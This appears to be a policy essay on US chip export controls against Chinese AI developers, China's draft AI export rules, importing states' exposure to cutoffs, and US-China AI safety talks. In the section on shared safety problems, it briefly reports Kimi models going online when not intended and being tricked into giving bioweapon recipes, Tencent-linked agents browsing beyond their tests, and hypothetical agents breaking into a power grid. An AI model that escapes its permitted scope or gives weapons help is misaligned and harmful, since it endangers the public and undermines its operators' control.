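Daniel Nishball of SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers AI data centres, told the Journal that the rule would "close the door to most Chinese lab remote access". Businesses are acting as if he is right. The Information reported that Moonshot had scrapped a $150 million deal for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. An unnamed source said bankers were reconsidering a plan to finance Nvidia chips for Aolani Cloud, a Singapore company that would rent them to ByteDance. The Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop all server shipments to the four Southeast Asian countries.

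Nvidia's halt goes further than the rule, which only requires a licence. A Malaysian university with no Chinese customers may have to wait for its chips as well. Efforts to slow Chinese models therefore also burden countries that have no dispute with the United States and few chips of their own.

Moonshot is now looking for computing power in Europe, where the same limit applies. Industry insiders told the Journal that Chinese companies were also exploring American and European data centres through local firms with no obvious ties to China. They called this risky and doubted that anyone could find large enough clusters that way. The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because chips that stay in the country are not exports. The Remote Access Security Act could close this gap if Congress passed it. Even without it, American cloud companies are easier to inspect than Malaysian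 ones.

Smuggling is harder to stop, and nobody has a reliable count of the chips involved. Mint reported that $1 billion worth of banned chips entered China in about three months in 2025, which would be about 33,000 chips at an assumed price of $30,000 each. If they were all H100s in one well-connected cluster, they could complete the largest known Chinese training run in less than three weeks. Smuggled chips probably cost more than this and are scattered among many buyers, but the calculation shows that even a small amount of smuggling could be enough for a single developer.

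The Journal's insiders say China has built several large clusters with smuggled hardware, including Blackwell chips, but that these fall far short of what developers need for training. Both claims can be true because a developer tests many designs before it commits to a final run, so one cluster can produce a flagship model without meeting the whole industry's demand.

The US government has been divided over enforcement. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company with data centres in the region, arranged for billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to go to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that his department and several others had wanted Megaspeed on the Entity List for months, but that the Commerce Department controlled the decision.

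Licensed sales could undo the controls more thoroughly than smuggling. The 879,000 chips approved by May 2026 have more than a thousand times the computing power of the November rule's licensing threshold. Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that each customer can buy up to 75,000 chips. About 10,000 could complete the largest known Chinese training run in two months. Several big Chinese internet companies have each obtained roughly that many, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

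The same article cites a Reuters report that around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China. That number is hard to reconcile with the 2.4 billion dollars in sales of H200s and related chips to China that Nvidia reported for the quarter that ended in October. At 30,000 dollars each, that would pay for only 80,000 chips. Whatever the true number, Washington cannot be sure of denying China computing power while it approves sales on this scale. Beijing's own import restrictions kept out some of the H200s that American officials had approved.

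### What the delay is for

BIS says in the rule that the restrictions will "undermine the ability" of companies from countries of concern to train advanced models on American chips (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). This explanation describes a delay but not how anyone should use the extra time.

Defenders against cyberattacks could use a delay to repair software. If Kimi K4 came out in July 2027 instead of January, they would have six more months before anyone could download it, about as long as the entire lag AISI measured for open-weight models. But they would gain that time only if no other developer published an equally capable model first. If DeepSeek's V5 does not depend on rented Nvidia chips, the rule may hardly delay it, and defenders could gain much less than six months.

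American developers of open-weight models could also use the time to offer companies a real alternative to Qwen and Kimi. Later restrictions on Chinese models would then do less harm to the United States. But the November rule gives these developers no money or chips, so this benefit depends on decisions outside the rule.

Triolo thinks Washington is using the time badly. In *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a Cairo Review essay apparently written in mid-2025, he argues that chip controls have blocked progress towards international safety rules, which cannot work without China. He also writes that the companies building China's best models are civilian, with little or no connection to the military. The Pentagon disagrees about some of them and includes Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu on its list of alleged military-backed companies. Even if the Pentagon is right, a delay to Kimi K4 would be little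 evidence that the Chinese army had lost anything, because an army can run older models on far fewer chips.

This condition has the least evidence of the four. Nobody appears to have measured what defenders or American developers achieved during earlier delays.

### The boost to Huawei

Chinese developers that cannot get Nvidia chips have more reason to make Huawei's chips work. DeepSeek and Z.ai have been building systems around Huawei's Ascend processors, according to Triolo. The Journal's unnamed sources said that training V5 mainly on Huawei hardware would show that Chinese chips can handle large frontier runs.

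Huawei partly makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system beat one of Nvidia's on some measures in 2025, as Silicon UK's *Chinese Companies Showcase AI Advancements* reports, but it used 384 chips to Nvidia's 72. Quantity is a bigger problem, because Huawei planned to make only about 750,000 of its latest chips in 2026, far fewer than Chinese companies wanted. Many of them are in one of China's largest data centres, in Inner Mongolia, which has about 7 percent of the computing power of the largest American one, according to Epoch AI's analysis.

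American restrictions on chipmaking equipment keep Huawei's output down, and the Journal puts China at least ten years behind in making the best chips. The November rule also makes it harder for Chinese designers to have advanced chips made in foreign factories. BIS has warned that using Ascend chips "risks violating" American export rules, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). The warning could discourage foreign buyers but is unlikely to stop a company in Beijing.

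Opponents of the controls, including Nvidia, say China should stay dependent on American chips. Officials who allowed H200 sales seem to have reasoned similarly, hoping to slow China's push for its own chips while withholding Blackwell, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. Beijing's response counts against this idea. An unnamed source told Reuters that Chinese companies held back from buying H200s after government guidance. Regulators also considered requiring companies that wanted imported chips to buy Chinese ones too. Mike Kuiken, vice chair of a congressional commission on China, concludes that Beijing has already decided not to depend on foreign technology.

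He may well be right about 2026, but the controls may still have played a part in the decision. Nvidia had about 95 percent of China's advanced chip market before the restrictions tightened. Four years of changing American rules gave Beijing a strong reason to look for another supplier, and one year of licences was unlikely to reassure it. China's dependence gives Washington leverage only while Washington can credibly threaten to stop sales, and that threat encourages China to prepare for a cutoff.

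Rui Ma, founder of the research firm Tech Buzz China, thinks tighter restrictions could speed up China's chip development but expects that "it is going to take a while". Chan also expects Chinese developers to fall further behind in the near term and to become less vulnerable to foreign restrictions over time. So for the next year or two, tighter restrictions will probably delay Chinese models more than they help Huawei, not counting the effects of retaliation, such as Chinese limits on exporting models.

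After that, the balance depends on whether Huawei's systems can run reliably for months at a time. Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out. If DeepSeek trains V5 mainly on Ascend chips and the model comes close to the best American ones, withholding Nvidia chips will delay China much less, although Huawei would still have to make enough chips for everyone else.

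## Depending on foreign models that can be cut off

Most governments import leading chips and frontier models and have none of their own to withhold, so officials in Washington and Beijing decide much of what they can get. When the US government restricted Fable 5 in June 2026, users in London, Tokyo and Berlin lost the model along with users in China, as The Spectator Australia (2026) complained. An importing state has to decide how far to depend on suppliers that take orders from another government, and what to keep in reserve in case it loses access.

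### Watching the traffic and cutting it off

The political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) called this kind of exposure "weaponized interdependence". Money, goods and information tend to pass through a few highly connected hubs in a network. A state with legal authority over a hub can monitor what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect"). Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines the aim as a bargaining advantage over others in the network.

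To use a network against others, a state needs both authority over a hub and domestic institutions that let it give the necessary orders. Farrell and Newman illustrate this with two networks. In financial messaging, which runs mainly through the Belgian cooperative SWIFT, the United States and its allies could both monitor other states and cut them off, as long as the allies agreed. On the internet, the United States could make its companies hand over information, but it had no institutions for cutting other states off.

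Hosted AI models are open to both effects, since a government can order its developers to hand over users' requests or close accounts. The June directive suggests that Washington now has a power over hosted models that Farrell and Newman thought it lacked over the internet. Anthropic switched Fable off the same day, whatever legal weaknesses the order had, so a foreign ministry that relied on the model would have gained little from winning in court months later.

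Neither effect applies to published weights run on the user's own machines, because nothing passes through a hub. The importer still depends on others for the download site, the chips and the next version of the model. The download site is the easiest of the three to replace. Hugging Face is an American company, but Alibaba runs a similar site in China.

Farrell and Newman argued against liberal scholars such as Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, who expected networks to have several hubs and dependence to run in both directions. Keohane and Nye's view fits AI models fairly well, because two countries supply strong models and many customers can switch between them easily. Farrell and Newman's account fits Nvidia's position in chips much better than it fits models.

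### China's draft export controls

China is now preparing to control exports of its models too. Farrell and Newman warned in *The Weaponized World Economy* (Foreign Affairs, 2025) that other powers could use chokepoints against the United States. China's main instrument is a catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. Beijing added algorithms to it in 2020 after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok, according to *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (The Straits Times, 2026).

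On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) and science ministry proposed adding 40 entries to the country's export controls, 23 of them on AI (MOFCOM, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, 2026). The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026) counts six AI entries that would ban exports and 17 that would require a licence. The bans would cover AI that writes and disguises malicious code, agents for defence and other highly sensitive systems, and models trained on what China classes as "core data".

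The entry that matters most to importers would require a licence for the core technology of large models, including their weights, source code and architecture. A model is covered if it meets any one of three thresholds:

- **Training of at least 10²⁶ operations.** No released Chinese model was known to have reached this when the draft came out.
- **At least 2 trillion parameters.** ChinaTalk lists Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two of Alibaba's Qwen3.8 models. Kimi K3.1 Pro has joined them since.
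- **A place in the global top ten at the time of export.** The ranking can be for performance, safety, training efficiency or number of requests, among other things.

The first two thresholds give such different results because of the mixture-of-experts design. A common approximation for the operations needed to train a model is

**C ≈ 6 × N × D**

where *N* is the number of parameters at work on each token and *D* is the number of training tokens. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses about 104 billion of its parameters at a time. If Moonshot trained it on 30 trillion tokens (an assumed figure), the run took about 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations, less than a fifth of the threshold. To reach 10²⁶, Moonshot would have needed about 160 trillion tokens. With all 2.8 trillion parameters at work on every token, 30 trillion tokens would have taken the run to five times the threshold.

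A developer could stay under the size limit by building a model with 1.9 trillion parameters, but the industry is moving toward larger models. Alibaba said in September that it planned models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters. DeepSeek V4, with 1.6 trillion, is below the limit, but the rule could still cover it because of its ranking. The draft names no official list, and the five most used models on OpenRouter in July were all Chinese. An importer should therefore assume that the rule could cover any leading Chinese model.

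Another entry would require a licence for models of any size trained on "important data", which broadly means data whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety. Jincheng Tongda & Neal explain that there are exceptions, for example if the data is lawfully public. Chinese developers rarely disclose their training data, so a foreign buyer could hardly predict which models this entry covers.

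What a developer would need also depends on how foreigners access the model. The table is based on the ministry's published answers to reporters and the summary in Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

| How a restricted model reaches foreign users | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| API, app, website or online software | Outside the controls |
| Small version that runs on the user's device | Outside the controls |
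| Weights that are already public | Outside the controls |
| New open-weight release | Automatic licence available |
| Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence available |
| Unpublished weights on a foreign company's servers | Ordinary licence |

Washington's June order stopped foreigners from using hosted models. The Chinese draft does not restrict hosted use but regulates the transfer of weights. This suits Chinese developers, who earn money from hosted use, but it favours the form of access that would let Beijing read foreigners' requests or cut them off. The ministry says developers will be able to release open-source models abroad almost as soon as they report them. If it keeps to that, importers lose little. But officials would learn of each release in advance, and could later make approval slower or harder to get.

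China has shown that export licensing can be disruptive even without a ban. In April 2025 it began requiring licences for several rare earths and the magnets made from them, and within weeks some foreign carmakers had to stop production lines because approvals came too slowly. A delay in licensing a new AI model would do less immediate harm, since the old model would keep working.

The rule could affect foreign cloud companies first. Z.ai already offers models through Amazon's cloud. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, expects the new requirements to delay or prevent some such partnerships, according to Shivam. Colville also finds it unclear how the promised fast approval would work.

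China's government presents the revision as routine and says it is meant to stop misuse. The ban on exporting malicious-code technology fits that purpose, but the size and ranking thresholds fit it less well because they measure commercial importance as much as danger. Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, says in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) that the catalogue can also stop foreigners from "cherry-picking" Chinese technology. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, says the authorities talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in July about limiting overseas access to China's best models, a sign of a stricter approach.

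### Registration now, licences later

The public could comment on the draft until 15 November, and the ministry does not appear to have issued a final version by 3 December. On 17 November, Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026) still described the revisions as proposed. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), which a legal directory posted on 3 December, also treats them as a draft, though the firm seems to have written it before the consultation closed.

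One part already took effect on 16 October. Exporters must now register before they sell a listed technology abroad, license it for foreign use or pass control of it to a foreign owner, including in deals that were under way on that date. ChinaTalk notes that earlier revisions of the catalogue had no such interim system, and that the form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open-source releases. Publishing weights under a licence gives foreigners permission to use them, so a cautious developer would probably register.

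Kimi K3.1 Pro is an early test of the draft. The model is well over the size threshold, and Moonshot published its weights in November, when registration was already compulsory. It is unclear whether Moonshot registered, but the draft did not prevent the release. The draft may even have encouraged it, because developers have a reason to publish large models before the licensing rules take effect.

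### How long downloaded weights stay useful

An importing state can keep a copy of a model like K3.1 Pro as insurance against a cut-off by either supplier. The copy costs almost nothing, so the machines are the main expense. Kimi K3 needs about twenty H100s, and a server usually holds eight, so a ministry would have to buy three servers. At an assumed 30,000 dollars a chip, the 24 chips would cost 720,000 dollars. Most governments could afford that for a small emergency service, but a national service would cost many times more.

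A stored model keeps its abilities, so one that can summarise planning applications today will still be able to in 2030. Its knowledge of events goes out of date, but users can partly make up for this by giving it recent documents. The more serious problem is that other people's models improve. A bank that defends itself with a two-year-old model may face attackers with new ones, and an exporter with an old coding model competes against companies with better tools.

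If a model is *L* months behind the frontier on release and a new version comes out every *m* months, a user who always installs the newest version is behind by an average of

**L + m/2**

months. With *L* = 6 and a release every six months, the average is nine months. With *m* = 12, roughly what VOA reports Moonshot could face without overseas computing power, the average rises to 12 months, even if Beijing never refuses a licence. American limits on Chinese developers therefore also make the insurance of a third country less valuable.

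If a country stops getting new weights, the gap grows by a month every month. A country that lost access at the end of 2024 would have been left with DeepSeek V3, released that December. It would have missed R1, which came out a few weeks later, and everything since. Such a copy would be a reasonable substitute for a few months, but after two years it would be adequate only for routine work.

New chips can be cut off as well. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Washington singled out five countries in its November chip rule because it sees "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there. Washington will watch for governments that tolerate evasion and could respond with import restrictions. Malaysia's trade minister has said data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use. A Malaysian hospital can keep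 running Kimi on the chips it has, but it may need American approval for the chips to run Kimi's successor. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, according to National Law Review, so the list of countries could still change.

### What importing states have chosen

Britain mostly buys American AI models. Its government signed a partnership with OpenAI in July 2025, and in October the Ministry of Justice arranged ChatGPT access for 2,500 of its staff. Officials get some of the best models without the cost of building them. The drawback became clear that December, when the United States suspended a wider technology agreement with Britain over disputes about food standards and a tax on digital companies. No British office lost access to a model, but the suspension showed that the United States would use technology cooperation to put pressure on an ally.

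Aspen Digital reports that British experts, in discussions it held with Chatham House in October 2024, said Britain relied on both the United States and China for new technologies and could not outcompete China in AI. One recommended building "friendships" in a web of middle powers. AISI's tests are also useful to American developers and officials, which may help Britain keep access to American models but gives it no legal right to that access.

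France has gone further towards building its own models. In January 2026 its armed forces ministry announced an agreement to use models from Mistral, a Paris developer, on infrastructure that France controls. The US and Chinese governments cannot switch these off. The ministry accepts weaker models in exchange for this control, and Mistral still needs Nvidia's chips. In 2025 it announced a data centre near Paris with 18,000 of them. The EU can use its AI Act to set terms for foreign models entering its market, but it cannot use the Act to make a foreign developer or its government keep supplying them.

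India draws on both foreign and domestic AI models. In January 2025 its finance ministry told staff not to use ChatGPT or DeepSeek on office devices. A day later the technology minister said India would host DeepSeek's open models on Indian servers. Both decisions keep official data in the country. India also subsidises computing power for local developers, including Sarvam, which presented a 105-billion-parameter model in February 2026. That model has less than 4% as many parameters as Kimi K3, so Indian companies that want the strongest models still have to use foreign ones.

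Singapore builds its Sea-Lion model on foreign weights. AI Singapore, a government-backed programme, based earlier versions on Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama before also adopting Qwen. If it switched again, it would have to repeat the model's training in Southeast Asian languages, but it has done that before. Attracting Chinese developers is a less reliable option. When Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore, Chinese authorities had the deal reversed. The draft catalogue would require a licence for similar deals.

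The United Arab Emirates combines American chips with models from several sources. In May 2025 it agreed to host a very large American-backed data centre campus in Abu Dhabi, and in November the US Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced chips, or their equivalent, for the Emirati company G42. By then, a university in Abu Dhabi, working with G42, had built its K2 Think model on Qwen. G42 had to remove Huawei equipment from its systems to work this closely with American suppliers.

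The table estimates what each would lose in three kinds of cut-off.

| State | No American hosted models | No new Chinese weights | No new American chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Offices lose their main AI tools | Little direct effect | Planned data centres shrink |
| France's armed forces | Little effect | Little effect | Mistral's next models slip |
| India | Companies lose the best models | Hosted copies age | Sarvam's next models slip |
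| Singapore | Companies lose the best models | Sea-Lion may need another base | Self-hosting stops growing |
| UAE | Companies lose the best models | K2 Think may need another base | The largest projects stall |

Losing access to new chips would hurt all five, including France, which has the most independent models. A state that wants to reduce its exposure should therefore buy chips early as well as spread its use across several models.

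Using two suppliers also gives less protection than it seems to. Suppose each has a 5 percent chance of cutting a country off in a given year. If the two risks were independent, the country would lose both suppliers in the same year about once every 400 years. But a crisis over Taiwan could make Washington and Beijing tighten their controls together. If shared crises account for 2 of the 5 percentage points, the chance of losing both in a given year rises to about 2 percent, or once every 50 years. These numbers are invented, but the risk of a shared cutoff is why a country with accounts at both OpenAI and DeepSeek should still keep downloaded model weights.

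### The American AI Exports Program

The US government wants other countries to choose American AI technology. An executive order of July 2025 created the American AI Exports Program, partly to reduce the world's dependence on AI developed by US adversaries. Groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, data centres, models, security and applications for foreign buyers. The Commerce Department chooses among the proposals, and federal agencies can support the selected ones with loans, guarantees and other finance.

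A package helps a country with little expertise because one group of suppliers makes all the parts work together. It could also give the country chips that are otherwise hard to get. But the buyer depends on one foreign government for every part. The order exempts nobody from export controls, so the US government could approve and finance a sale and later restrict the model that came with it.

Suppliers can offer some protection by contract. In April 2025 Microsoft promised European governments that it would challenge in court any order to suspend its cloud services in Europe, and that it would keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland. A similar promise for a closed model would require a trusted third party to hold the model's weights and release them after a cut-off. Developers would resist this because of the risk of theft, and Washington might forbid it. A package could more easily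 include a good American open-weight model as a fallback, which the buyer could keep using even if the rest of the arrangement ended.

### Does the off switch weaken the case for a boycott?

The Fable order leads MacCarthy to doubt that Washington could organise a worldwide boycott of Chinese models, as it tried to do with Huawei's equipment. In MacCarthy's view, countries will not give up published Chinese weights because they want a supply of models that Washington cannot switch off. *Battle with Anthropic is the start of a new conflict*, an opinion article in the Oman Observer, likewise calls the Fable shutdown a warning that the US government would control the "on-off switch" wherever American models spread through an economy.

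The American controls lasted 18 days and affected two models, while Anthropic's others stayed available. Defenders of the American position can argue that this limited the damage, but buyers are more worried about the next order, which could last longer. China's draft controls give those defenders a better argument because they show that Beijing may restrict its models too. Future Chinese weights are therefore less dependable than the argument for relying on them assumes, though China's controls would not affect the copies importers already have.

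The Huawei case also shows that allies may join a boycott without trusting Washington more. In January 2020, Britain allowed Huawei a limited role in its 5G networks. That May, the United States restricted the company's access to chips, and in July Britain banned new Huawei 5G equipment because it could no longer count on a secure supply. American pressure worked partly by making Huawei a less reliable supplier. Participants in Aspen Digital's discussions cited Huawei as an example of Britain's limited room for manoeuvre.

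The same method would work badly against downloaded models. Huawei needed chips to keep delivering equipment, but a downloaded copy of Kimi K3 can run without further help from Moonshot. Washington could instead put pressure on the user by refusing chips to countries that run Chinese models. The November rule doesn't do this, because it applies based on who uses the chips, not which model they run. A country that needed Nvidia's chips badly enough might give up Chinese models, but it would have even more reason to look for other chip suppliers.

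The best reply to MacCarthy is that countries need open weights for this purpose, but not necessarily Chinese ones. A good American open model would be just as safe from a later order once a country had downloaded it. Participants in the Washington discussion that Aspen Digital summarised also recommended offering the world American open-weight models. If such models matched Kimi and Qwen on quality and price, a country could give up the Chinese ones and still be protected from a cutoff. In late 2026 they did not, so MacCarthy's argument still applies to a boycott of downloaded weights.

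The risk of being cut off is a weak argument against boycotting Chinese apps. DeepSeek or Beijing can turn off DeepSeek's app, so the only protection it offers beyond ChatGPT's is a second supplier. A government could agree to Washington's request to remove the app and still keep DeepSeek's weights on its own servers. Washington would be more likely to persuade importers if it asked them only to remove the app.

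## Talks with the government of a rival AI power

An importing state keeps foreign weights in reserve partly because a crisis between Washington and Beijing could cut off new models. In September 2026 the two governments held the first session of a new dialogue on AI and agreed to set up a channel for notifying each other of AI incidents, even as their dispute over chips was getting worse. What each side gains and gives away in such talks depends on the kind of information they exchange.

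### What two governments can exchange

| Exchange | What it reveals to the rival | What it could prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Incident notices | That a developer lost control of a system, and how quickly it noticed | Retaliation for an accident that looks like an attack |
| Risk assessments | Which dangers a government fears, and where it feels exposed | Neglect of a danger that only one side has spotted |
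| Test methods | How to measure a dangerous skill, which can help in training it | Releases after weak tests or none |
| Test results | How strong closed or unreleased models are | Releases based on a wrong guess about what attackers can already get |
| Limits on development | Little through the promise, a great deal through inspections | Systems that neither side could control |

An incident notice can be short. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power company during a test, Washington could tell Beijing when the break-in started, which internet addresses it came from, what the agents had reached and whether the American company had stopped them. None of this would help a Chinese developer build a better model, so the main drawback is embarrassment.

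Test methods are more sensitive. Measuring hacking skill requires realistic targets and a program that checks whether each attack worked. A developer that has both can run its own model against the targets thousands of times and adjust the weights to make successful attacks more likely. Handing over the tasks would also spoil them for later tests. A government can avoid both problems by keeping the tasks to itself and describing only its procedure, such as how many attempts a model gets and whether its filters are on.

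Sharing test results for open-weight models reveals little to a rival, since CAISI and AISI already publish some. Sharing results for closed models shows a rival how far behind it is, but could also help it make safer decisions. DeepSeek, for example, can apply its release policy properly only if it knows what the leading closed systems can do.

### Sharing safety without sharing know-how

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from an American research organisation, starts from a Cold War precedent. The United States gave the Soviet Union technology for permissive action links, the coded locks that stop anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation, because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for the United States too. Earlier contacts between experts from the two countries made the cooperation easier.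 The lack of such contacts hindered similar cooperation with China and Pakistan.

AI safety techniques are harder to share than locks because many of them also make models more useful. RAND describes three ways this can happen:

- **Direct use.** Developers train models on people's ratings of their answers. The method can teach a model to refuse dangerous requests or to repeat party ideology.
- **Repurposing.** A developer can use a test of hacking skill to train that skill.
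- **Insight.** Research into how models work internally has occasionally led to more efficient designs, which help developers who are short of chips.

A fourth concern is that making a technology safer encourages people to take more risks with it. American officials withheld the locks from Pakistan partly because they feared Pakistan would then keep its weapons at higher readiness. Similarly, a Chinese general might put a model in charge of something important because it had become somewhat more reliable, even though it was still not reliable enough for the job.

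RAND therefore recommends less technical topics, such as procedures for managing risk, "red lines" (levels of ability or behaviour that call for special caution) and incident reporting. The United States could also learn something from China about incident reporting, since all three Chinese AI regulations in force when RAND wrote required some form of it.

The advice is still sound, though the risk of leaks has probably shrunk. Chinese developers are now close to the frontier, so the United States would lose little by discussing techniques that are already public, but it still has private tests and unpublished results to protect. RAND accepts that Chinese researchers would eventually discover most American secrets but argues that even a few months' lead could matter, especially if progress speeds up.

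### The case for talking

Both countries face danger from criminals and terrorists who use AI. Anyone who downloads Kimi K3 can use it to attack a hospital in Shanghai as easily as one in Chicago. Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent listed runaway agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons skills to non-state groups as possible topics. Washington can slow a Chinese developer by withholding chips, but only Beijing can order that developer to test a model before release or keep its weights private. Talks are the obvious way for Washington to ask Beijing to give such orders.

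The two sides also have similar problems with their own models. American security companies say that Moonshot's Kimi models have gone online when they were not supposed to, and that users can trick them into giving recipes for biological weapons, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026). In October a group of researchers with roots in California reported a "fleet" of agents linked to the Chinese company Tencent seeking information from a map app. Tencent said some agents had browsed the web in unintended ways during tests of other companies' models, and that it had found no deliberate targeting.

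Nobody treated the Tencent episode as an act of state, but a break-in at a power grid might be seen as one. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how either government could currently assure the other that such an intrusion was not a deliberate attack.

A notice helps only if an attacker would be less likely to send one than a government with a real accident to report. The effect on the odds that an intrusion was deliberate is

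**odds after = odds before × P(notice if deliberate) / P(notice if accidental)**

Suppose officials in Beijing think there is a 40 percent chance that an intrusion was deliberate. They expect Washington to send a notice after 80 percent of accidents but only 10 percent of deliberate attacks, because a notice would alert the victim. If a notice arrives, their estimate of the chance that the intrusion was deliberate falls to about 8 percent. If they think Washington would claim an accident just as often after an attack, their estimate stays at 40 percent.

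The absence of a notice is also evidence, and with the first set of numbers it raises the chance of a deliberate attack to 75 percent. A channel that one side neglects could therefore make an accident look worse than if there were no channel. A developer may need days to discover that its own agents were responsible, so the two governments should agree in advance how long a delay is normal. The figures are invented, but the same problem would arise with any figures that assume Beijing expects honest notices.

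The third argument for talks is that they provide information about the other side. Former American officials say safety talks would give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). This is true, but it gives Chinese officials a reason to say little. Chinese commentators were already suspicious in July, saying Washington wanted talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand (Asia Times 2026). Chinese companies also have reason to stay silent, since they fear disclosures that might hurt their reputation abroad, according to Kyle Chan of Brookings.

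### The case against

Besides the leaks that RAND describes, another objection is that neither side can check the other's promises. An outsider can see a large data centre from space, but not whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Inspectors could find out by examining records of the work, but these are among a developer's most valuable secrets. A limit on the size of training runs would therefore require more trust or more access than the two governments have.

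Promises about military AI are even harder to verify, because an army can change a weapon's software in minutes. It can also keep a human in the process without giving that person a real choice. An officer who approves three hundred targets an hour on a machine's advice has little time to weigh each one.

Critics also worry that China uses talks to gain time. Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese political scientist quoted in *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), says the Communist Party's goal was "to keep dragging things out and keep talking". But talks gain Beijing time only if Washington holds back a measure it would otherwise have taken. Washington did hold back from adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, but this probably conceded little, since other rules already kept the best American chips from Chinese developers. A promise to hold back future chip rules would concede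 far more, and Washington has not publicly made one.

A limit on development raises a similar worry. The United States would keep its lead if both sides stopped at their current level, but its rival would catch up if only the United States slowed down. President Trump told CBS News in November that he didn't mind guardrails but did not want to put the country in "a deep second position". His objection is reasonable against a one-sided pause but has little force against incident notices, which don't slow either side's development.

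### From Geneva to Washington

The United States and China held their first official AI talks in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed at a meeting in Peru that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. The understanding is narrow and does not provide for inspections, and Washington had already adopted the same rule for its own weapons. Still, it put Beijing's position on record. The two governments did not hold a second round of the Geneva talks before Biden left office.

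Trump and Xi agreed to start a new intergovernmental AI dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* The first session took place between 20 and 23 September, during trade negotiations in New York and Washington. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports that Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng, who lead those negotiations, also lead the dialogue.

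At the Washington summit that followed, Trump and Xi agreed to set up the incident channel and to hold another session by the end of November. The two governments described the result in similar terms, but Washington calls it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and says both leaders agreed to use that term, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Beijing still says "AI" and only "respects the US side's wording", as Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports. The lack of a definition of an incident matters more than the disagreement over the name.

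### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

The accounts of the next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, differ much more. The White House had published no account by 20 November, so the American version comes from what officials told the press.

| Subject | American statements | Chinese written account |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | Trump: the two leaders will "do some joint guardrails" | Both sides should communicate more about safety risks and keep AI under human control |
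| Military AI | Bessent: humans must be involved in major military action | No such agreement |
| Chips | Trump: China should get only older chips | Not mentioned |

Trump made his remark about guardrails at a press conference on 20 November. According to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), a report from the American broadcaster NPR, he gave no details of what the guardrails would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them. It is therefore unconfirmed that the two sides have already agreed on "minimum guardrails". Beijing's account is consistent with a plan to negotiate guardrails, but it lists no rules.

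Bessent's account of the military agreement is more specific, but he gave two versions in the same interview. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he said both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that no "major military operation" should start without a human. The first version would cover a single drone choosing a target. The second might cover only the decision to begin a campaign, after which the drones could act alone.

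No written statement released after the talks includes either version, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that the governments have not said how they would monitor compliance. The 2024 nuclear understanding covers much less but is firmer because both governments wrote it down.

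### An incident channel without a start date

The White House gave no start date when it announced the channel. It also didn't specify which incidents the channel would cover or what each side would report, according to the Greek technology outlet InfoCom. On 10 November Bessent described plans for the dialogue, including a direct line for serious incidents and exchanges on how to evaluate models before release. He did not say whether the line was working, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026). Neither government appears to have reported using it.

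A working line would not guarantee an answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers and Beijing declined. Officials seem to know that this is a weakness, because the September summit also called for faster work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). AI incidents also need technical staff on call at both ends, because a diplomat can't do much with a list of internet addresses.

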